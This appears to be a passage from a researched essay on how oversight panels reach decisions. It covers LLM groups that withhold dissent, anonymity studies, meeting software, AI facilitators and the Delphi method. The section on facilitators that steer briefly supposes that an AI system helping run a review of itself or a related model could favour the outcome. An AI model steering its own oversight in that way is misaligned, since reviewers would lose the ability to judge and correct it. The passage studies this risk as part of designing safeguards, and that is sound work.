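Newer models have the same weakness, and a good chair can largely overcome it. In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), 12 models averaged 26% on HiddenBench when they spoke in a fixed order. Babu and colleagues added a controller that followed simple rules. After each message, it could ask a model to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, or it could call on the model that had spoken least. Average accuracy rose to 83%, and groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026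 model, went from 43% to 100%. Accuracy fell most when Babu and colleagues stopped the controller from calling on quiet models. A human chair could use the same rules, though these results don't show how well they would work with people.

People may need less prompting than models. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026), groups worked on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. Human groups almost always brought up a card that only one member had picked at the start, while groups of models often didn't mention it. But the puzzle is not a true hidden profile, because every member can see all the cards.

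Models can also keep quiet about their disagreement. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out how much silence a group can afford. Let *c* be the chance that a member who disagrees with the visible majority gives the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the chance that such a member then comes to believe it. Let *γ* be the net rate at which open disagreement moves members towards the right answer. If nearly everyone starts out wrong, the few who are right can win over the rest only if

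(1 − *c*)*γ* > *ca*

which means that *c* must be below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, for instance, the group can recover only if dissenters hide their views less than about 55% of the time.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. On three of the four sets of tasks, groups gained less from discussion the further they were above their limit. Models that reason before they answer hid their disagreement less often than other models, but they adopted the majority's view more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own answer. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, shared more of the decisive facts and gained more from discussion. Models hid their disagreement more often when told to value cohesion, and less often when told to answer honestly.

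## What anonymity changes

A reviewer who doubts that a system is safe may still vote to approve it because the head of the project wants to release it, or because everyone else has already said yes. The usual remedy is to hide participants' names, and the people who built meeting software in the 1980s relied on it heavily. Hiding names makes people more critical in some settings, but experiments have not shown that it leads groups to better decisions.

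### What a panel can hide

A panel can choose separately whether to hide who wrote each comment, who its members are, and how each member voted. When people type unsigned comments in a meeting room, they can see who is present but not who wrote what. If a secret panel reviews a developer's product, the developer might read every comment without learning who was on the panel. A panel can also discuss openly and then vote by secret ballot. It can hide names from some people only, for example by letting the chair see who wrote each comment.

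People may not feel anonymous even when their names are left off. McLeod (1997), in *A Comprehensive Model of Anonymity in Computer-Supported Group Decision Making*, distinguishes technical anonymity, the removal of names, from social anonymity, the feeling of being anonymous. In one experiment she reviews, 76% of the people in unsigned discussions said they could not tell who had written what, but 82% were unsure whether others could. A reviewer with that doubt may hold back as if she had signed her comment.

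### Why hiding names should help

An objection from a junior engineer often counts for less than the same objection from a director. Without names, readers have to judge the objection itself. Nobody can punish an author they can't identify, so people should also feel less pressure to agree. They should also be less afraid of being judged, a fear that cut students' output in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments. *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research* (Pinsonneault and Heppel, 1997) lists the expected benefits as wider participation, more honest evaluation of ideas and better decisions. One group of researchers suggested that a manager could treat anonymity as "an on-and-off switch", turning it on for problems that called for it.

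Some social psychologists instead expected anonymity to make people impulsive and hostile. Postmes and Lea (2000), in *Social processes and group decision making*, point out that the optimists and the pessimists both assumed that hiding names weakens the group's influence on its members. They disagreed only about whether that was good.

### The early experiments

*Effects of Anonymity and Evaluative Tone on Idea Generation in Computer-Mediated Groups* (Connolly, Jessup and Valacich, 1990) tested anonymity together with the tone of the discussion. Groups typed ideas into brainstorming software, either anonymously or under their names. In each group, someone working for the experimenters (a confederate) typed either supportive or critical comments. Anonymous groups with a critical confederate produced the highest number of original solutions and the most comments. Named groups with a supportive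 confederate produced the fewest of both, but they were the most satisfied and thought they were the most effective. The average quality of a solution was the same in all conditions.

*The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher, 1990) reports another experiment from the same year. People who commented anonymously wrote more, criticised and probed more, and more often built on other people's ideas. These behaviours would be useful in a search for flaws.

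Most of these groups never had to decide anything, but in 1990 Joey George and colleagues did ask for a decision. Their students typed possible solutions to a problem, merged them into one list and voted electronically for the best. Anonymity had no overall effect on the discussion or on the quality of the decision. In a 1995 experiment by Suzanne Weisband and colleagues, groups of mixed status discussed ethical dilemmas, and hiding names also changed neither who took part nor who had influence. In some groups the experimenters labelled high-status members as low-status, but 54% of participants in those groups still worked out the others' status.

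### Twelve studies together

Postmes and Lea combined 12 independent studies of anonymity in meeting software, with 1,432 people in 332 groups. They ran a separate meta-analysis for each of six outcomes. The results are correlations, where 0.1 is a small effect and 0.5 a large one. A positive correlation means anonymous groups scored higher.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of anonymity |
|---|---|---|
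| Original solutions | 10 | 0.12 (could be chance) |
| Quality of the decision | 8 | −0.02 (could be chance) |
| Members' satisfaction | 7 | −0.01 (could be chance) |
| Members' rating of effectiveness | 3 | −0.28 |
| All remarks | 9 | 0.17 |
| Critical remarks | 6 | 0.51 |

Anonymous groups made more comments, especially critical ones, but did not make better decisions. The 95% confidence interval for decision quality runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so a large benefit is unlikely in groups like these. A small gain in the number of solutions is still possible. McLeod, who reviewed many of the same experiments three years earlier, concluded that anonymity generally helps groups produce ideas. The low rating of effectiveness comes from only three studies and may not hold up.

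The extra criticism also depended on whether group members could see one another. When they could, the effect of anonymity on critical remarks was 0.68. When they couldn't, it was 0.19, which could be chance. In a 1991 experiment by Jessup and David Tansik, anonymity made people in the same room more critical but people in separate places less critical. A panel that works remotely, as many now do, therefore can't count on anonymity to make its members more critical.

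None of the studies recorded what people were criticising, so their counts of critical remarks don't measure how many real flaws people found. Postmes and Lea suspect that some of the criticism was irritation with the software, which would explain why groups that criticised more also rated the system as less effective.

Most of the groups in these studies met only once, for 30 or 40 minutes. Pinsonneault and Heppel argue that the effect of anonymity depends on how much members care what the others think of them. So the meta-analysis is good evidence that anonymity does not improve decisions among people who barely know each other, but weaker evidence that the same is true of colleagues.

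### Speaking up without being heard

*The Eyes Have It* (McLeod, Baron and colleagues, 1997) offers one explanation for why more criticism might not produce better decisions. In groups making an investment decision with a hidden profile, people who held the minority view argued for it most often when they typed anonymously. But their arguments had the most influence on both the group's decision and other members' private opinions when the group talked face to face.

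An unsigned objection carries little risk for the person making it, but it may also be easy to ignore. Someone who objects in person shows that she is willing to be seen doing it, and the others have to answer her. McLeod and colleagues did not isolate the reason, though, since the face-to-face groups also spoke while the anonymous groups typed.

### When anonymity makes people conform

Postmes and Lea argue that hiding names does not always weaken a group. In their social identity account, anonymity has two effects. It makes people less accountable, so they can ignore norms they dislike without being punished. It also hides the differences between members, so people who already feel part of the group see themselves less as individuals and more as members, and follow the group's norms more closely. Which effect is stronger depends on whether members accept the norm as their own.

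Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001) tested the second effect in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*. Students in separate cubicles first unscrambled sentences full of words about either efficiency or caring for others. They then competed as a team against another group, which was meant to give them a sense of belonging. Finally, they discussed by computer how an overloaded hospital should cope. Only some groups saw photographs of their members during the discussion.

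Afterwards each student privately wrote down the best solution, and raters scored how efficiency-minded it was on a five-point scale. Groups without photographs followed the words they had seen, scoring 3.70 after the efficiency sentences and 2.51 after the caring ones. Groups with photographs did not. (They scored 2.98 and 3.75, a gap in the wrong direction that may be chance.)

In a second experiment, only two members of each group of four saw the efficiency words. In groups without photographs, the other two used more and more efficiency words as the discussion went on, so the norm had spread to them. The norm did not spread in groups with photographs.

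These experiments were small, with 21 groups and 16, and psychologists have since had trouble reproducing many effects that depend on word tasks like this one. Members were also anonymous only in a narrow sense, because every message carried a code such as A1 that let them tell one another's messages apart. But the idea has wider support. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, combined 13 articles and found that anonymity slightly increased conformity (0.16), with a larger effect when people could not see each other's appearance (0.33). By contrast, *Anonymity, Social Identification, and Online Social Influence* describes an experiment in which 229 people read arguments about abortion. Those who identified with the writers moved towards their view, but it made no difference whether the writers were identifiable.

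In *Experiments in group decision making, 3*, Hiltz, Turoff and Johnson (1989) had managers from one company discuss risky choices by computer, under either their own names or pen names. The company had a cautious culture, and the pen-name groups made the more cautious choices. The pen names may have strengthened the company's norm of caution, but McLeod suggests that the managers chose cautiously because they doubted the pen names would protect them.

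### A panel that approves and a panel that objects

The two accounts give opposite advice to some panels. Suppose one panel belongs to a product team that is proud of releasing on time, and its norm is to approve. Another consists of security specialists who are proud of finding problems, and its norm is to object. If both panels stop showing names, the accounts predict the following:

| | Norm is to approve | Norm is to object |
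|---|---|---|
| Original argument | More objections | More members willing to call the system sound |
| Social identity account, members share the norm | Fewer objections | More objections, including weak ones |
| Social identity account, members resent the norm | More objections | More members willing to call the system sound |

None of these experiments used a panel that approves or rejects a product, so the table shows only predictions. Hiding names is a concern when a loyal product team reviews its own system, because it could remove the last individual doubts from the team's discussion. If the pressure to approve comes from managers the reviewers distrust, hiding names should help under either explanation.

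A group's norms probably matter more than whether its members are anonymous. *Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001) reports two studies in which groups faced a decision much like a hidden profile. A norm of critical thought improved the groups' decisions, but a norm of keeping consensus did not. Groups that valued consensus also gave more weight to the facts everybody already knew.

### What anonymity costs

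Names help readers judge who is likely to be right. A warning about a cryptographic weakness deserves more attention when it comes from a cryptographer than from a lawyer, and in the murder-mystery experiment it helped when everyone knew who the experts were. Anonymous groups seem to miss this information. In *Anonymity and consensus in computer-supported group decision making* (2000), they worked harder to make their messages persuasive, put more effort into managing the discussion and found ways to label one another. They reached consensus about as often as named groups.

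Anonymity may also weaken responsibility, since nobody can praise or blame an unknown author. Postmes and Lea retell a case in which two members of an anonymous group filled the discussion with silly comments until the third gave up and joined in. That is an anecdote, and the extra remarks that the meta-analysis found in anonymous groups don't suggest that people generally stop working. A chair who can see the names can also deal with members who do stop.

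Small groups may not be able to hide authorship. In a panel of three, a member who guesses at random which colleague wrote an unsigned comment will be right half the time, compared with one time in 11 in a group of 12. The content can also identify the author. If only one reviewer read the logs, a comment about them shows that she wrote it, so anonymity protects people least when they share facts that nobody else has.

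Wrong guesses about who wrote a comment also do harm. In *Attribution accuracy when using anonymity in group support systems*, Hayne and Rice (1997) asked members of seven established work groups who had written each anonymous comment. The members were right only about 12% of the time, so writers were fairly safe from detection, but colleagues could easily be blamed for comments they hadn't written.

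### Anonymity in peer review

Academic peer review is closer to overseeing AI than a student brainstorm is, because specialists examine a long technical document, disagree about it, and help decide whether to accept it. For *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024), Rastogi, Song and colleagues randomly divided 701 papers and their reviewers at a 2022 AI conference into two halves. Each paper's three or four reviewers first wrote separate reviews, then discussed the paper on a typed forum. Only reviewers in one half could see one another's names. The meta-reviewer overseeing each discussion saw the names in both halves.

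Reviewers posted slightly more when their names were hidden, with 0.53 comments per paper against 0.46 when names were shown. The increase came from senior researchers. Junior researchers posted equally often either way, though the original argument would lead us to expect the increase to come from them.

Senior reviewers had more influence when names were visible. Rastogi and colleagues looked at papers with both senior and junior reviewers and compared each reviewer's initial score with the final decision. With names visible, a senior reviewer's score was closest for 50% of papers and a junior's for 25%, with ties making up the rest. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 29%. Both this result and the one on comments are close to what chance could produce. The researchers also had no way to tell which decisions were right, so the senior reviewers may have deserved their extra influence.

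An AI model rated the anonymous and named comments as equally polite. Reviewers did not report feeling safer when anonymous. In a survey that fewer than a quarter of them answered, their comfort with giving their opinion averaged 3.85 out of 5 when anonymous and 4.10 when named, a difference that could be due to chance.

About 7% of respondents had encountered dishonest behaviour that visible names made possible. Some described reviewers who leaked their colleagues' names to a paper's authors, or people who pressed them to review a certain way. Respondents also pointed out that famous researchers sometimes reveal who they are in an anonymous discussion to win it.

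### Which steps should hide names

The case for hiding names is strongest while people are looking for flaws. Unsigned comments tend to be more critical, and a reviewer can prove a crash by reproducing it, whatever their reputation. If reviewers search alone and a facilitator merges their lists, leaving the names off has almost no downside.

Seeing other people's scores can sway voters even when names are hidden. Rastogi and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time after seeing made-up scores from fictitious colleagues. The facilitator should therefore keep every first vote secret until all of them are in.

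Anonymity suits discussion less well, because members need to know who has the relevant expertise, and a minority seems to persuade better in person. If a large difference in rank is likely to silence people or settle the argument, a typed discussion could show each member's field but not their name or rank, although in a small panel the field may be enough to identify them. A reviewer who raised an objection anonymously can also choose to claim it during the discussion and defend it.

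Keeping the panel's membership secret is a separate measure. People whose product is under review may try to pressure the reviewers, as some authors do in peer review, and they can't easily do that without knowing who the reviewers are. The chair should still know, so that somebody can check for conflicts of interest and ask whoever wrote a vague warning to clarify it.

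## What meeting software did to group decisions, and why organisations dropped it

As well as hiding names, the software in the electronic meeting rooms of the 1980s and 1990s divided meetings into steps, recorded everything people typed, and counted their votes. It seems to have improved decisions when groups used it alongside conversation, and to have harmed them when typing replaced conversation. Even where it worked well, it usually needed a skilled person to run it, and organisations struggled to retain such people.

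### From agenda to vote

Suppose 12 managers at an insurance company have a morning to choose which three faults in the claims system to repair first. A few days earlier, the executive who called the meeting plans it with a facilitator, who will run the procedure without giving opinions about claims. They agree on what the group must produce, divide the morning into steps and choose a tool for each step. They also write the question that will appear on the screens, which must be specific because a vague question would produce answers too general to use.

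On the day, each manager has a keyboard and a view of a large shared screen. For half an hour they all type in faults and comment on one another's entries, usually anonymously, producing perhaps 90 entries. Over the next hour they go through the list aloud while the facilitator merges duplicates and groups related entries, until about 15 faults remain. Each manager then privately rates every fault from 1 to 10, and the software immediately shows the average and the spread. Where ratings differ widely, the facilitator asks for the reasons on both sides, and the group rates those faults again. The managers leave with three faults to repair and a printout of everything they typed.

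Some tools in such a room, like the shared list of faults, help people communicate. Others structure the decision. For example, the managers could agree to weight harm to customers at 70% and ease of repair at 30%, then score each fault on both. A fault that scored 8 for harm and 3 for ease would get 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. Dennis and Wixom (2001), in *Investigating the Moderators of the Group Support Systems Use with Meta-Analysis*, found that groups made better decisions with decision tools than with communication tools alone, but produced the same number of ideas with either.

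### Did groups decide better?

Two early meta-analyses of meeting software, by Poppy McLeod (1992) and by Izak Benbasat and Lai-Huat Lim (1993, covering 31 experiments), found that groups using it made better decisions but took longer and were less satisfied. *A Meta-Analysis of Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Participant Satisfaction in Group Support Systems* (Dennis, Haley and Vandenberg, 1996) also found better decisions among groups that used the software in the same room.

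Baltes, Dickson and colleagues (2002), in *Computer-Mediated Communication and Group Decision Making*, then reported the opposite, that groups that communicated by computer made worse decisions than groups that met in person. Fjermestad (2004), in *An analysis of communication mode in group support systems research*, reviewed 145 experiments and found that the most common result was no difference. Only 29.2% of the comparisons with face-to-face groups favoured the software.

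| Compared with face-to-face or unsupported groups | Decision quality | Time | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeod (1992) | Better | Longer | Lower |
| Benbasat and Lim (1993) | Better | Longer | Lower |
| Dennis and colleagues (1996) | Better | Longer | No effect |
| Baltes and colleagues | Worse | Longer | Lower |
| Fjermestad | Better overall, though "no difference" was the most common result across all outcomes | Longer | No clear difference |

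The reviews disagree less than they seem to, because they did not all test the same thing. Baltes and colleagues studied computer-mediated communication, in which people type to each other instead of talking. This includes a bare chat window with no agenda, facilitator or voting tool. The insurance managers typed for half an hour and then talked for most of the morning. Dennis and colleagues found that groups produced ideas better when they only typed, but made decisions better when they both typed and talked, as the managers did.

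Group size and time limits matter too, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose people speak 150 words a minute and type 40. Only one person speaks at a time in a conversation, so a group of any size produces 150 words a minute. Three people typing at once produce 120, and 12 people produce 480. Typing therefore slows down a group of three and speeds up a group of 12, although nobody can comfortably read 480 words a minute. If an experimenter stops the discussion after 20 minutes, the three typists will have exchanged 2,400 words instead of 3,000. With no time limit, they could reach 3,000 in another five minutes.

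The reviews partly support this. Dennis and colleagues found that large groups gained significantly more from the software than small ones, which gained little. In Fjermestad's review, the software did unusually well when groups made decisions through messages that members could read and answer at different times. It had better results in 46.4% of those comparisons, perhaps because nobody had to type under time pressure. But Dennis and Wixom found that virtual teams made worse decisions than teams using the software in the same room, so working remotely may have its own drawbacks.

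Fjermestad's 29.2% also sounds worse for the software than it is. Suppose the software improves a result by half a standard deviation, enough for the average group using it to beat 69% of groups without it. An experiment with 20 groups in each condition would detect this only about a third of the time, and nearly all the rest would be recorded as "no difference". If the software did nothing, only about 2.5% of comparisons would significantly favour it by chance. So 29.2% is roughly what a moderate benefit would produce in small experiments, although it could also mean that the software helps a lot with some tasks and not at all with others. Researchers may also have left some disappointing experiments unpublished, which would make the percentage too high.

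### Matching the tool to the task

In 2001, Alan Dennis, Barbara Wixom and Robert Vandenberg tried to explain the mixed results with their fit-appropriation model, in which the result depends on two things. The first is fit, meaning that the software gives the group the kind of help its task requires. A group producing ideas mainly needs a way for everyone to contribute at once, while a group choosing among ideas also needs help processing information, such as a table of scores. A chat window alone is therefore a poor fit for a group that has to choose.

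The other is appropriation, or how well the group works the tool into its own way of meeting. Training, a facilitator, or software that allows only the next step on the agenda can support this. Without such support, a group may ignore an excellent scoring tool and argue as usual.

When Dennis, Wixom and Vandenberg sorted past experiments by fit and support, groups with a good fit and enough support produced more ideas, took less time and were more satisfied than groups without the software. This reversed the usual finding that the software made meetings slower. Fit mattered more for decision quality and the number of ideas, while support mattered more for time and satisfaction. Dennis and Wixom's separate meta-analysis found that facilitation also improved decision quality.

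The model's inventors developed it to explain results they already had, and "fit" is flexible enough to explain many patterns after the fact, so a new experiment is a better test. In *Does Fit Matter?*, Fuller and Dennis (2009) had teams repeat the same kind of task with software that suited it well or badly. The teams with poorly fitting software did worse at first, as the model predicts, but they soon worked around the software's limitations and the gap closed. Most experiments on meeting software end before a group has time to do that, so they may exaggerate how much the choice of tool matters to a panel that meets every week.

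### What happened in organisations

Early reports from workplaces were far more favourable than the laboratory results. *Case and field studies of group support systems* (Fjermestad and Hiltz, 2000) reviewed 38 workplace studies and found that the software improved performance in 91.5% of cases.

Workplace groups often had advantages that student groups lacked, such as a real problem to solve and an experienced facilitator. But field studies often lack a comparison group and tend to rely on participants' own impressions, which are prone to the illusion of productivity. Researchers also seldom published accounts of sessions that failed. Some of the evaluators had a stake in the product. In *Electronic Meeting System Experience at IBM*, Vogel, Nunamaker and colleagues described two field studies of software that IBM and the University of Arizona had jointly introduced at IBM. The trade article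 *Electronic Meeting Systems* notes that Nunamaker co-founded a company in 1989 to sell the software he had helped design.

Customers were less loyal than the reports suggest. In the Netherlands, the number of organisations paying for maintenance of meeting software peaked at 29 in 1999. Between 1998 and 2001, new contracts fell by half, and about as many organisations cancelled as signed up.

Two Dutch organisations show what determined whether the software stayed in use. The Rotterdam port authority adopted it in 1999 to train its emergency services for disasters. Trainers wrote a scenario, participants typed what they would do at each stage, and the trainers marked the answers. Before the software, at least five senior trainers had to attend each session because it left no record. With it, one trainer could run the session and the others could mark the saved answers later. The steps were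 the same every time, so people learned them quickly, and the port kept using the system.

The Dutch foreign ministry bought the same kind of software for any meeting that might need it. It trained about 25 facilitators, but every meeting required different tools in a different order, and nobody could predict when the next one would be. Then the system's main supporter moved to another job, the money for training and facilitation ran out, and use of the room quickly declined.

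*Collaboration Engineering with ThinkLets to Pursue Sustained Success with Group Support Systems* (Briggs, De Vreede and Nunamaker, 2003) describes the foreign ministry's problem as a general one. Occasional users find it hard to understand what each tool is for, so organisations hire experts to run the meetings. But an expert who only helps with occasional projects is hard to justify in a budget and tends not to stay long in the job.

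### Who does the work and who benefits

Jonathan Grudin argued in *Groupware and Social Dynamics* (1994) that software for groups often fails because it gives extra work to people who get little in return. His standard example is the shared calendar, which lets a manager find a meeting time with one click, but only if everybody else keeps their calendar up to date, including people who never call meetings. In the early 1990s, many of them didn't keep theirs updated. Managers also decided which software to develop or buy, and they noticed the benefit to themselves more readily than the extra work for their staff.

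Grudin describes a company whose work management software prompted any employee who reported a "priority problem" to send progress reports to the chief executive. Employees stopped reporting problems. When the system detected this and alerted an administrator, they wrote a program that periodically opened their files and changed the dates so that everything looked up to date. The company eventually removed the system. An incident log for an AI product could fail in the same way if the engineers who fill it in get nothing from it but more questions from management.

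People may also not want a record. Grudin describes a management group that considered using software to record each issue with the arguments on both sides, but dropped the idea because the manager wanted the group to appear united. For an oversight panel, a record of who objected and why might be one of the most useful things the software could produce.

Software for groups eventually became normal. Duckert and Bjørn, in *Revisiting Grudin's eight challenges for developers of groupware technologies 30 years later*, observed two companies in 2023 and found that people took it for granted in their daily work. Yet they concluded that the mismatch between work and benefit remains. The tools that became routine, such as email, video calls and shared documents, mostly help people communicate, and the group still has to work out how to reach a decision.

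### Turning facilitation into a script

If expert facilitators leave, an organisation can perhaps keep what they know. Briggs and colleagues proposed breaking this knowledge into small scripts called thinkLets. Each one specifies a tool, its settings and the words to say to the group. Following a script for a first vote, for instance, the chair might open the rating tool, set a scale from 1 to 10, keep the results hidden until everybody has voted, and then ask about the item with the widest spread of ratings. An organisation could combine several scripts for a meeting it holds often, and its own staff could run it.

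In *Facilitator-in-a-Box*, Briggs, Kolfschoten and colleagues (2013) built the scripts into software that guides a group through each step. People with no training in the tools or techniques could use it to run a well-designed process. The group then doesn't need to find an expert, but this doesn't show that it will make better decisions.

This approach may suit reviews of AI systems, at least routine ones. A panel that checks each new version of a model could use much the same steps every time, as the Rotterdam trainers did. But a human facilitator can notice that one reviewer has gone quiet, or that the group has agreed before discussing the evidence, and change the plan, which a script can't do.

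### Language models as facilitators

Language models can now do some of this noticing for much less than a human facilitator charges. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 316 professional meeting facilitators in the United States, the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that writes a statement a group can agree on. It is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Typically, five people who never talk to one another each write a private paragraph on a question such as whether 16-year-olds should vote. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how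 each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and gives the group the most popular drafts. The members rank those, write private criticisms of the winner, and receive revised statements to rank again.

In 75 other groups, one member acted as a human mediator and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after Tessler and colleagues adjusted for length. In one set of groups, the share of groups with everyone on the same side of a question rose from 23% to 39% after they used the machine. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer together.

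But an overseeing group needs to be right, and its members can agree and still be wrong. Suppose the three reviewers, who each hold two private objections to a system, use the machine. Its statement could bring the six objections together for the first time if the reviewers write down all their reasons, but if they write only that they favour approval, it will produce a well-written case for approval. Tessler and colleagues trained the machine to write statements that people would endorse, and it doesn't check facts.

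Two later experiments used tasks with a right answer. Alsobay and colleagues gave 281 groups of five a hidden profile in which they chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With good facts counted as +1 and bad ones as −1, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message telling them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a human or GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Both facilitators had the same instructions, which were to make sure everybody was heard and to keep track of the pros and cons.

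The model got groups to share more information, mainly because the least active members took part more. But neither the model nor the human facilitators significantly improved the groups' decisions. The human facilitators were volunteers from the same online pool as the other participants, so we can't infer much from this about trained professionals.

Córdova and colleagues tested an AI facilitator on groups of three, and it improved their decisions. After each message, one copy of GPT-5 scored three possible actions from 0 to 100 for how useful they would be at that moment: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or arguing against an early favourite. Another copy wrote a message only if the top score was above 70. In some groups everybody saw the facilitator's messages, and in others each member had a private facilitator. Both versions raised the success rate by the same amount.

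Better timing or a newer model might explain why this facilitator succeeded where the earlier one did not. But the task was also easier, because each member's facts favoured a different candidate and the group therefore began with disagreement, which helps with hidden profiles. The people choosing a city had all started with facts that favoured the same wrong answer. Even so, groups with a shared facilitator mentioned on average only 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

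The result also depends on what counts as success. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitation made unanimous votes much more likely. Some of the gain could therefore come from groups in which two members already had the right answer and the third switched to it. Under majority voting, those groups would have been correct without facilitation.

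### When the facilitator steers

A facilitator influences a decision without voting on it, by choosing what to leave out of the summary and which agreements to challenge as premature. Long before AI, some managers used electronic meeting rooms to make a decision they had already taken look like the group's own. One worked out an annual budget, asked the group to set spending priorities, and overruled them when they didn't match it. The participants rebelled, and the manager soon lost a vote of no confidence.

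Steering by an AI system could be harder to notice. When Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people, opinions in different groups shifted the same way on several questions. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards one side moved further in that direction, and found no reliable link. That counts against the most obvious kind of bias, but because the check compared groups with one another, it could have missed a bias that affected every group equally.

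Opinions also moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In groups that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. The machine still gave minority views a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, although minority members made up 29% of these groups on average. This may be fair for a political compromise, but on a safety panel it could persuade the one reviewer who has seen the deleted log file to accept a balanced paragraph that mentions the file.

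Córdova and colleagues limited the risk by withholding the facts about the candidates from the facilitator, so it couldn't deliberately push for the right answer or a wrong one. It could still repeat a member's mistake in a summary and make it sound established. None of these experiments used a facilitator that favoured a particular outcome, as an AI system might if it helped run a review of itself or a closely related model.

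A panel that uses an AI facilitator should therefore choose a model unrelated to the one under review, and its members should record a first vote before they read any summary. The facilitator's messages should go to everybody. In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, private messages produced no better decisions and participants liked them less. Some complained that each member got different ones. Shared messages also let the reviewer who found the deleted log file check whether the summary left it out.

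## How the Delphi method works and whether it improves estimates

The Delphi method replaces group discussion with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. The result is usually a number, so researchers can check its accuracy when they know the true value. In experiments, answers have usually been slightly more accurate in the second round than in the first. The most likely explanation for this improvement also helps predict when a second round would make answers less accurate.

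### The procedure, round by round

Suppose an organisation wants to know how likely a criminal group is to write working malicious software with the help of a new AI model. A facilitator recruits seven security specialists, doesn't tell them who the others are, and sends each the same briefing. The facilitator must specify in the question how skilled the criminals are, how long they have and what counts as working, or the specialists will answer different questions.

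In the first round, each specialist privately writes down a probability and usually a reason for it. Suppose the answers are 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 80%. The facilitator sends everyone the median, 30%, and the quartiles, 15% and 50%, which mark off the middle half of the answers. The facilitator often also summarises the arguments for higher and lower figures, without saying who made them.

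In the second round, the specialists read the summary and answer again, and some change their figures. If the new answers are 20%, 20%, 25%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 80%, the median rises to 35%. The facilitator can run more rounds until the answers stop changing much, and then reports the last median as the panel's estimate. The specialist who still thinks the figure is 80% doesn't have to agree to the lower estimate.

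In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) gives a purpose for each feature. Anonymity stops a dominant person from swaying the others. Communicating only through the facilitator's summary cuts out irrelevant talk. Using the median reduces the pressure to conform, because panellists don't have to agree on one answer and every answer still counts.

The method is slow and can be expensive with human experts. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

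### Dalkey's experiments

In 1968 Norman Dalkey's team at RAND tested the method on paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. They didn't know the answers but knew enough to guess. The highest answer to a question was often 10,000 times the lowest.

One experiment compared questionnaires with meetings by splitting ten graduate students into two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by discussion and ten by questionnaire. In the discussions, the students had to list what they knew, work out several ways of reaching an answer, and try to agree. The group using the questionnaire came closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions. This is weak evidence, because a fair coin tossed 20 times comes up heads at least 13 times in about 13% of trials.

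In another experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the group's median and quartiles, answered again, and then discussed the questions in twos and threes. The feedback improved the group's median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

The main result comes from 11 groups that answered 220 questions between them. After feedback, 89 of the group medians were more accurate, 80 were the same and 51 were less accurate. When a median changed, it improved 64% of the time. No group had more medians get worse than get better, but Dalkey acknowledged that the average gain in accuracy was small.

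To test whether the students improved only because they thought about each question twice, Dalkey asked two groups to answer again without feedback. One group waited a day, then improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. The other waited half an hour, then improved on four and got worse on seven. A comparison group that received feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. These differences are small, with only 20 questions per group, but there is no sign that a second try helps by itself.

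Dalkey also tested whether sharing reasons makes estimates more accurate. In one group, students whose second-round answers fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers explained their reasons, and the whole group read a summary of these before the third round. This group was no more accurate than one that saw only the numbers.

### Why a second round can help

Dalkey divided each group into people who kept their first answer, whom he called holdouts, and people who changed it. The holdouts tended to be more accurate to begin with. Those who changed their answers mostly moved towards the group's median, and those who had started furthest from it moved the most.

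These two tendencies are enough to improve the average. Suppose the true answer is 100. Two panellists who keep their estimates average 100, and three who change theirs start with an average of 200, so the group's mean is 160. If those three move halfway to the group's mean, their average falls to 180 and the new group mean is 148. The estimate improves because the panellists who knew most kept their answers, even though the others learned nothing about the subject.

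The same process can make the estimate worse. Suppose the holdouts are stubborn and wrong, with an average of 300, while the three movers are exactly right at 100:

| | Accurate holdouts | Inaccurate holdouts |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 100 | 100 |
| Average of the two holdouts | 100 | 300 |
| Average of the three movers, before and after | 200, then 180 | 100, then 140 |
| Group mean, before and after | 160, then 148 | 180, then 204 |
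| Error of the group mean | 60, then 48 | 80, then 104 |
| Gap between holdouts and movers | 100, then 80 | 200, then 160 |

In general, let *h* be the share of panellists who hold out, *H* their average answer and *M* the average answer of the movers. If the movers go a fraction *s* of the way to the group's mean, then

change in the group's mean = *h*(1 − *h*)*s*(*H* − *M*)

In the first example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 × (100 − 200), or −12. The mean always moves towards the holdouts, so a second round in effect gives them extra weight. If nobody holds out, *h* is zero, and the mean stays the same however closely the panel comes to agree.
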